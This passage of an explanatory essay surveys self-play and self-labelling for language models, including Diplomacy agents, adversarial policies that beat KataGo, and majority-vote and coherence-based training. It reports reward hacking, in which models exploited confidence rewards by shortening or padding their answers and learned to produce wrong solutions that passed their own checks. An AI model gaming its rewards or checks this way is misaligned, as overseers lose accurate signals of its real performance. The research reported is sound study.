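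As a result, even the first games, played with random moves, had a winner. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared AlphaGo Zero with his proposal for training systems that answer questions. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even when both sides play at random, and that Christiano's system would have no such signal.

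A proof checker's verdicts are just as exact, but it would reject practically every random string of symbols. The difference is easy to quantify. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is what a fair coin toss reveals. Two equal Go players, however bad, have p near 1/2 and get about one bit from each game. At a success rate of one in a hundred the figure is 0.08 bits, and at one in a million it is 0.00002. A prover that starts from random symbols would learn almost nothing from a perfect checker. Pretraining on human text raises p to a level where the verdicts become informative, which is a job that human games did not have to do in Go. It may be part of the reason why AlphaProof began with human proofs.

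Essays and translations have no exact verdict at all, only raters' opinions or predictions of them.

### An opponent that keeps pace

In self-play, the task gets harder exactly as fast as the learner improves, without anyone adjusting it. Each side wins about half the games (ignoring any advantage from moving first), so each result provides close to one bit of information. A beginner facing an opponent 1,000 Elo points stronger would win about 0.3% of games and get only 0.03 bits from each on average.

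A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as a model improves. Once the model solves 99% of them, marking its answers right or wrong provides as little information as when it solved 1%. A second model can write new problems, but it needs a way to measure their difficulty. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the solver's success rate measures difficulty where a program can check the answers, but that difficulty is ill-defined in open-ended domains.

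Difficulty is also a poor guide to value. Brown gives the example of a model that is rewarded for stumping another model, and so asks it to multiply 30-digit numbers. This is very hard for a language model but teaches it little that anyone wants it to learn. Go doesn't have this problem because the whole aim is to beat strong opponents, so playing a stronger one is always relevant practice.

### A search that improves on the policy

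AlphaGo Zero's tree search also gave it a dependable policy improvement step. The nearest counterpart for a language model is to reason at length before answering, or to write many answers and pick one. Both can help a great deal, but less dependably. Brown gives the example of recalling a person's date of birth. Without web access, a model has either learned the date or it hasn't, and longer reasoning yields at best an educated guess. He also doubts that long reasoning would have helped GPT-2 much, because a model needs a certain level of ability before extra reasoning is useful. AlphaGo Zero's search had to be useful almost from the start, with a network that began untrained.

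Searching for the best of many answers works only as well as the available method of judging them. The number of options is a smaller obstacle to the kind of tree search that works in Go than it looks. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, but a trained model gives nearly all of them a negligible probability.

### A game in which self-play is safe

The last property is the least obvious. Let u(x, y) be the average result for a player who uses strategy x against an opponent who uses y. For finite two-player zero-sum games, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

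max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

as long as players may choose at random among their moves. Call this common value v. A strategy that achieves the left-hand side earns at least v on average against every possible opponent, including opponents it has never met. If the players take turns at each side of the board, v is zero and the strategy at least breaks even. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, nobody can gain an edge over a player who picks each option a third of the time.

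When neither of two copies can improve against the other, both have found such a strategy, so a player in such a game needs only itself as a training partner. With enough computation and memory, sound self-play algorithms can in principle solve any finite game of this type, according to Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

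Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each can keep left or keep right, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. If two populations of drivers each train only against themselves, one may settle on the left and the other on the right. Drivers then score 1 when they meet someone from their own population and 0 when they meet someone from the other. More training of this kind would not help, because neither population is making mistakes in the encounters it trains on.

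Most uses of language resemble the drivers' problem. Bakhtin and colleagues say that an agent that learned to communicate from scratch, by cooperating with copies of itself, would almost certainly not speak English. *Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum essay, compares a language model that trains on its own talk to an isolated community whose speech drifts into a dialect. A second model could translate the dialect, but it would have to learn from human text, so it would face the same shortage of data.

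### Five tasks

| Task | Perfect, cheap simulator | Exact verdict | Opponent that keeps pace | Search that reliably improves | Self-play safe against anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes: the checker applies each step | Yes, but random attempts all fail | No: someone must supply new theorems | Often: the checker rejects invalid steps | No opponent, but the rules are fixed |
| Program with tests | Mostly: run the code | Only for what the tests cover | No: someone must supply new tasks | Often: run, read the errors, revise | No opponent, but users' intentions matter |
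| Translation | No: it would have to predict readers | No: several versions can be good | No | Sometimes: compare drafts | No: both languages are conventions |
| Medical advice | No: nobody can simulate a patient exactly | Late and noisy: did the patient recover? | No | Sometimes: if the model knows the relevant facts | No: adviser and patient cooperate |
| Poem | No | No: readers disagree | No | Unclear: no fixed standard of "better" | No: it depends on a shared culture |

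Formal proof comes closest to Go. It isn't a two-player game, but this matters little, because the checker's rules stay the same whatever the model does and no private convention can develop. A prover mainly lacks a supply of theorems at the right level of difficulty.

Translation shows what can go wrong when developers try to supply a missing condition. Suppose two models earn a reward when one translates an English text into French, the other translates it back, and the result matches the original. Checking the match is exact and takes little compute. But the models could score perfectly by leaving the text in English or inventing a code, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the intermediate text is French.

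For the poem, developers might use another model as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested such judges on 150 examples chosen to contain a trap, such as a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. GPT-5.1 preferred the right answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 36% (guessing would give 50%). With a written list of criteria, both reached 75%. Ordinary examples would presumably be easier, but training steers a model towards answers that exploit these traps, because the judge rewards them.

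A task with a row of noes may still be trainable by other means. Brown's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. Nobody can easily verify whether a report is good, yet he says the models do extremely well at the task. His evidence is mainly that people like the product, and he doesn't describe how OpenAI trained it. Yu and colleagues' survey found that research on self-play for language models is concentrated in domains with checkable answers, so self-play has been tested much less on the tasks in the other rows.

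### Diplomacy: strong players with the wrong conventions

Experiments with the board game Diplomacy separate skill from convention unusually well. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever holds 18 wins. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Attacks usually need support from another unit, often another player's, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

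In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. DORA averaged a score of 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so self-play worked here despite the game's complexity.

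In the full game, the researchers played one agent against six copies of another. If a game ends in a draw, a player with C supply centres scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts, so equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%. Two of the opponents, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from people. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot, a stronger program, added search to networks that had learned from human play. The last agent in the table started from human games and then trained by self-play.

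| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent with a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

The most informative results come from two runs of DORA that used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. Each did badly when all its opponents were copies of the other. A simple lack of skill can't explain this, and human weaknesses played no part. Each run seems to have settled on its own way of cooperating, as the two populations of drivers did. Skill made up for some of the mismatch, since DORA still scored above an equal share against the weaker DipNet.

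DORA later played 50 games against people in a tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues ran for their 2022 paper. Its average score was 13%, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. That is a roughly average result, although DORA's two-player version had easily beaten experts.

The 2022 paper's remedy was to tie the agent to human play throughout training. Its new agent, Diplodocus, looks for a policy π that maximises

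expected score − λ·KL(π, τ)

where τ is a network trained to imitate human players and λ sets the price of moving away from it. AlphaGo Zero's search has a penalty of the same form, but its network changes with every round of training, while τ stays fixed on what people do.

The best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to τ·e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and B's expected score is 0.05 higher. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15% of the time, and with λ at 0.01, about 94%. Diplodocus models the other players as staying fairly close to human habits, but picks its own moves with a much smaller λ. It can therefore play better than the people it learned from while still predicting what they will do.

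In the 200-game tournament, where each game had one agent and six people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third. The margins of error are too wide to show that either version was better than the best humans, but both scored far higher than DORA.

An agent that started from human games and then trained freely still drifted away from human play. It scored 15% against a mixed pool of programs, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Paquette and colleagues had already seen a milder case, in which self-play made their agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

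Developers commonly use the same kind of penalty to keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. In a competitive game, that penalty would mainly slow the agent down, but in a cooperative task it also preserves the conventions that make the agent useful to people. Human text shows a language model how to do things well, and it also establishes what words mean and what people expect from a request. Self-play might replace human text for the first purpose, but a model can't learn conventions, such as *chat* being the French word for a cat, through reasoning alone.

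Self-play produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little room to cooperate, so having more than two players is not in itself the obstacle. The Diplomacy work does not show how much human data an agent needs to learn the conventions, and it could be far less than developers use now.

### KataGo: superhuman on average, beatable on purpose

Go has all five properties, so self-play ought to give its best results there. But the guarantee of safety against any opponent applies only to a perfected strategy. Go is much too large for training to perfect one, so real programs fall short of that guarantee.

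In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an adversary program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not see or change KataGo's parameters.

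The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

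| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 simulations | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

(The first two rows are for KataGo with the rule against early passing, the others for KataGo without it.)

KataGo needs only about 64 simulations a move to be superhuman, and ten million simulations take over an hour on good consumer hardware. More search helped KataGo against the adversary, but it couldn't reliably compensate when the network misjudged positions. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

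The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It wins only by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

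Self-play probably contributed to this weakness, even though it always provides an evenly matched opponent. A copy of KataGo also evaluates the ring as safe, so it never attacks one, and KataGo never learns to defend it. Correct win-or-loss labels didn't help either, because they cover only the games that training produces.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo lost none of 50 games against the original adversary with only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move.

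*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. Retrained adversaries beat all three defences.

- KataGo's own repairs: a new version of the ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations a move. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games at 512 simulations.
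- Nine rounds of attack and defence: the final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. An adversary trained separately won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks harder.
- A different type of network: the researchers trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. An adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 simulations.

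The third result rules out the convolutional network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only opponents of its own strength and style has little incentive to explore. But they can't exclude a more general weakness of neural networks, and they tested no comparable program that had learned mainly from human games. So the experiments don't show that human data would have prevented the problem. People rarely build such rings on purpose, so a collection of their games might not have contained enough examples.

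DORA had a similar flaw in two-player Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) report that DORA beat top human players but lost 90.5% of games to an agent trained specifically to exploit it.

A language model may likewise solve almost every problem in a test and still fail on a kind of problem that its training never produced, even in mathematics and programming, where a checker can grade answers exactly. Users who look for such failures may find them. Repairing a known weakness in Go took fairly little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

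## Self-labelling: when the model marks its own work

Most language tasks have no rule for scoring a finished answer correctly. Developers can pay people to score answers, subject to the limits of human judgement, or have the model score its own. Self-labelling means training a model on labels or rewards it produces itself, with no outside check of each one.

AlphaGo Zero also produced all its own training data, but the rules of Go determined who won each game, and those results kept correcting the network's evaluations. A self-labelling model has no such outside check. When it favours a wrong answer, it labels that answer correct and trains on the label.

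Such training could improve a model even though every label comes from the model itself. The model might judge answers better than it produces them, or many of its answers taken together might be more reliable than any one of them.

### Judging an answer and producing one

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the first possibility an exact definition. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers by the true standard. A judge, g, marks the answers, and only those with good marks are kept. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that results:

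gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f)

In self-labelling, the same network produces the answers and judges them. As a made-up example, suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and when it marks its own work it passes 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of all its answers, 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% are right and pass, and 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% are wrong and pass. So 64% (32/50) of the passed answers are right, a gap of 24 percentage points over the original 40%. If the model passed right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

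Training on the answers that pass the filter teaches the model to give answers of that quality on the first attempt. So when the gap is positive, filtering is a policy improvement step, as search was for AlphaGo Zero.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from several families, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, by sampling 128 answers to each question. On school mathematics, the gap was close to zero or negative for the smallest models, even though they answered some questions correctly. With some marking methods, the gap relative to each model's room for improvement grew with the computing power used in pretraining among larger models.

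Their sudoku result is more surprising. On four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering, even though checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. Filtering added 17 points to the 8.8% accuracy of a Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters, and nothing to that of the 7-billion-parameter version. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, filtering requires a model that can carry out the check.

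On trivia questions the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. However, these models could tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, but often reopened when the models were then trained on unrelated facts, because they lost the ability to recall an answer faster than the ability to recognise it.

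The two studies also tested different skills. Davidson and colleagues mainly offered the models wrong answers chosen in advance, while Song and colleagues had each model mark its own mistakes. Self-labelling depends on a model rejecting its own mistakes, which are probably harder to reject because they are the wrong answers it finds most plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version, the models started giving the new answer but accepted both as correct. A model in that state would reward itself for out-of-date answers.

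### Votes, confidence and marks

The best-known method relies on the second possibility, that many answers together are more reliable than one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and used the most common final answer as the label. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers.

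| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

(AIME is a difficult American school competition, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.)

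After training, the model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the majority-vote labels becoming more accurate as the model improves during training.

Some of these gains may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. A base model often loses marks because it doesn't put its answer in the form the test requires, and almost any training on answers in the right form will fix that. In their experiments, Song and colleagues saw two models improve by more than filtering could explain, and traced the excess to formatting.

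Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so it isn't much use for essays or advice, but a model's confidence can be measured on any text. Researchers have rewarded models for giving their own output a high probability, or for concentrating their predictions on a few next tokens. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rewards and found that models learned to exploit some of them in ways that had little to do with being right.

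If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, short answers have an advantage. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a joint probability of about 0.00003. Models trained with this reward wrote ever shorter answers. When the reward was instead based on low uncertainty averaged over all the tokens, models padded their answers with repeated text, which is very easy to predict. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

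A third method is to have the model mark each answer itself, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024). This can be used for any kind of writing, but models mark their own answers too generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to mark their own answers out of ten, every model's most common mark was ten. Combining different ways of marking helped. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, one way of marking gave a gap of 5.3 points and another gave 2.8, but keeping only the answers that passed both gave 7.7.

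### Sharpening

Suppose a model gives a certain answer to a question with probability 0.40, and every other answer is less common. With enough samples, the first answer wins the vote and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. As in the earlier example of the back-pain treatments, training includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the current policy π. The best new policy π′ is then

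π′ ∝ π · exp(r/β)

where r is the reward and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With β = 1, the majority answer's share becomes 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087, and the other answers keep their total of 0.60. The new probability is 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.60), or 0.64. Two more rounds raise it to 0.83 and then 0.93.

The calculation is the same whether or not the answer is right. If the right answer is a different one that started at 0.35, its probability falls to 0.21, then 0.10, then 0.04 over three rounds of training. The chance that five attempts include the right answer at least once falls from 88% to 19%.

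Sharpening means shifting a model's probability towards the answers it is already likely to give, whether or not they are right. He et al. proved that training on majority votes leads to sharpening if the majority answer to a question stays the same throughout training and each update raises that answer's probability. The model then ends up giving the original majority answer every time. (The assumption about updates needs to be slightly stronger, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1.) He et al. also extended the analysis to confidence rewards, which likewise favour answers the model is already likely to give.

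The theorem treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one question can change the model's answer to another. Experiments are therefore needed to show how closely real training follows the theorem.

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Later, the model's answers to each problem became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five rewards they tested, and tuning the training settings mostly changed how soon it fell. Even with the most stable combination of settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

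The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward, to see how training affected individual answers. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong.

Song and colleagues had found something similar with models that judged their own answers. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds in models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, rose for small k and fell for large k. The models therefore became more reliable on a first attempt but lost some of the rarer correct answers.

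Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the error in a majority label into chance, which more samples reduce, and bias in the model's usual answers, which they don't. The researchers point out that identifying this bias generally requires outside supervision. Their method trains more cautiously on questions where the vote could easily have gone the other way. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 settings, but it deals only with chance.

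Another approach, in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to accept a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong. This should remove many bad labels, but not those where the model is consistently wrong. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most methods of this kind still depend on how often the model gives each answer.

### Why small sets of questions are safer

Small training sets are an exception to the rise and fall. He and colleagues ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model learned to agree with itself at the expense of accuracy. Training on the 40 questions of a mathematics competition was also safe, and improved results on a different competition as well.

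The proposed explanation is that a model can become certain of its answers to 32 problems without changing much else. Training on 512 problems changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as training on 32 did. The same effect would explain why TTRL looked so successful, since its benchmarks contain at most 500 questions each.

In a more extreme test, the researchers chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. Training still improved its scores on two competitions. Almost none of the labels were correct, so they can't have taught the model correct answers. The model may have learned to present its answers properly, or to follow the line of reasoning it already favoured more consistently, which helps on any question where that reasoning is right. A rise in test scores after self-labelling is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good.

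He et al. think the way to avoid collapse is to use rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as those from a proof checker or a program's tests. Their experiment tested this only indirectly, because the model did the checking itself. It proposed solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and then checked the arithmetic in response to a separate prompt. Rewarding solutions that passed this check worked much better than rewarding confidence. The share of correct rewards dropped after about 200 steps, as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that passed its own checks, but then recovered.

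The model was still checking its own answers, though, so this was self-labelling on a task with a large generation-verification gap. The method also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version that had already learned to follow instructions succeeded with both. The experiment supports basing labels on checks rather than confidence, but it doesn't test a checker that the model can't influence.

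### Labels that fit together

The methods so far label each question separately. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, labels a whole set of examples together, looking for labels that make sense as a group. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed it at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. Each example is a claim, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", and the label is true or false. ICM gives a set of labels the score

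U = α·P − I

P measures how well a base model can predict each label from all the others. The model assigns a probability to each example's label, given the other examples and their labels, and P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between P and I.

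Here is an example with invented probabilities, based on one in the paper. There are four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. In this example, α is 20.

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | α·P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −8.4 | 0 | −8.4 |
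| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −28.5 | 0 | −28.5 |
| All true | 0.93 | −5.8 | 4 | −9.8 |

(I is 4 in the last row because the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice, once in each order.)

The first two rows are equally consistent. The first scores higher only because the base model has learned from human text what "harmless" means, which makes those labels easier for it to predict. The last row shows why the score includes the penalty I. Giving everything the same label makes each label very predictable, so without the penalty this row would score highest. It would also score highest here with α at 50, the value Wen and colleagues usually started from, because P would then outweigh the penalty. This is one reason their method also repairs contradictions directly.

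Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the best one.
4. Accept the change if U goes up. If U goes down by Δ, accept it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T falls during the search.

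Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor starting point. In one test, Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, and accuracy dropped only moderately.

After the search, the researchers trained a model on the labels and tested it on new examples. The table compares ICM with two other sources of labels.

| Task | ICM | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
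|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% |

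Many people believe the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, yet ICM's labels for this test were nearly as useful as the correct ones. But some people have already corrected these misconceptions in writing, so the model could have learned the truth from text. The result therefore doesn't settle the worry about errors that everyone shares, as in Silver's flat-earth world, where nobody had written the correction.

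The Alpaca result is weaker evidence that ICM beats human judgement than it looks. The test labels were majority votes of four people, while each human training label came from one person. ICM therefore predicted what a group of people would say better than individual people did. This is useful, but it may be another case of averaging out individual mistakes.

The clearest case of a model surpassing human raters is judging bloggers' gender from their posts. Five people were right only 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, while the model trained on ICM's labels was right 80% of the time. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's judgement. Training on the correct labels gave almost the same result as training on ICM's, which suggests that the base model could already detect the relevant patterns and only needed to learn which question to answer.

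Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. They used ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model for reinforcement learning. They trained a second chatbot the same way, using Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average. The ICM version did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were particularly good.

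The scores came from another Anthropic reward model rather than from users, so they show how well each chatbot met that model's standards. People still chose the three qualities used in training, but they didn't have to judge any of the responses, a task that becomes difficult when a model knows more than its raters.

ICM fits the sharpening account only partly. It creates its labels once, before training, so the model's later changes don't affect them. But its mistakes do follow the model's own preferences. When Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels that were just as accurate but had random errors, models learned less from them than from ICM's labels. This suggests that ICM's errors were consistent with how the model already understood the task.

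### When the labels fit the wrong idea

ICM finds labels that express one idea clearly, but that idea may not be the one the researchers had in mind. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems. They defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The preference was arbitrary, so the model could not have learned it from human text.

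More worryingly, the model could find a different idea that looks plausible. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argued that the usual tests make this unlikely, because truth is the most obvious difference between their examples. The researchers, including Fabien Roger, who had also worked on ICM, did not run ICM because it takes a lot of compute. They instead tested a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate, in which a model labels examples repeatedly, using its previous labels as a guide each time. They also tested methods that read an answer from the network's internal activity.

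The first test added distractions to the mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points in most cases, and a change of tense by less than two. The loss seems to depend on how much the distraction stands out to the model.

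Political statements were harder still. Each statement in this test was true or false and leaned left or right, and its truth was unrelated to its leaning. When the researchers asked for truth, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than truth, though such labels would look coherent. In a similar test on rude comments, most methods detected toxicity even when prompted to detect sexual content, but the stand-in for ICM did better.

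The second challenge was unbalanced data. People looking for malicious computer scripts usually have a collection in which almost every script is safe. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a safe script above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training scripts were safe, no method that learned from them without labels scored above 0.75. A method trained on correct labels for a much easier, unrelated task reached 0.87 with a larger model. The effect of imbalance was less predictable in mathematics, where some methods did well even when every solution in the training set was wrong.

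The third challenge was questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which a good method should label with low confidence. All the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

Combining several methods, or adding some correctly labelled easy examples, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that several of these tests are artificial, and a developer who knew about a particular distraction could try to remove it. But self-labelling is most useful when people can't check the answers, and then they might not notice that the labels were based on the wrong idea. This matters a great deal for human supervision of advanced systems, which a later section covers.

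### Where the information comes from

If nobody supplies labels, something else has to explain how self-labelling can match training on correct ones. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical answer: the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

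where each term is the probability of an answer given the answers before it. ICM's P is similar, except that it predicts each label from all the others.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the most likely answer to each question. In an example from the paper, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard is the most popular burger sauce, or tied for it, at 35%, and ketchup has the same share for chips, but only 17.5% of people have mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips. Answering each question separately gives mustard and ketchup, while the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both. Considering the questions jointly uses what the model has learned about which answers tend to occur together.

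Qiu and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of methods that favour coherent answers, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the probabilities P come from the best available approximation to the process that produced the true answers. They argue that, for language, this approximation is a pretrained model. They acknowledge that a method with a better worst-case guarantee can still do worse on typical cases, and that they have not compared coherence with rival methods directly.

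Qiu and colleagues also respond to the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. They argue that a false theory has to fit everything the model learned in pretraining, and most such theories contradict a lot of it. This is a good reply for theories that conflict with many well-documented facts, but it is much weaker for Canavan and colleagues' political statements. Left and right are real patterns in human text, so labelling statements by political side contradicts nothing the model learned. Qiu and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether pretraining is enough to single out the right set of answers.

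One of their experiments suggests that coherence can reveal errors that a direct judgement misses. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and wrong but convincing ones. A very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it evaluated them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did, so a score based on this effect ranked the honest ones higher. GPT-5 had been told to deceive, and mistakes that arise naturally may not show the same pattern.

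The strongest evidence that pretraining supplies the information comes from experiments that change the pretraining. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) first tried self-labelling with 1,024 questions on several models. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen models with extra pretraining in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved at science for a while and then collapsed, and Llama models failed. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

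They then trained a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 solutions with the full reasoning written out. After this training, majority voting produced substantial gains. It did not when they followed the extra text with the same problems and only the final solutions. The self-labelling method was the same each time, so the difference came from what the model had learned beforehand.

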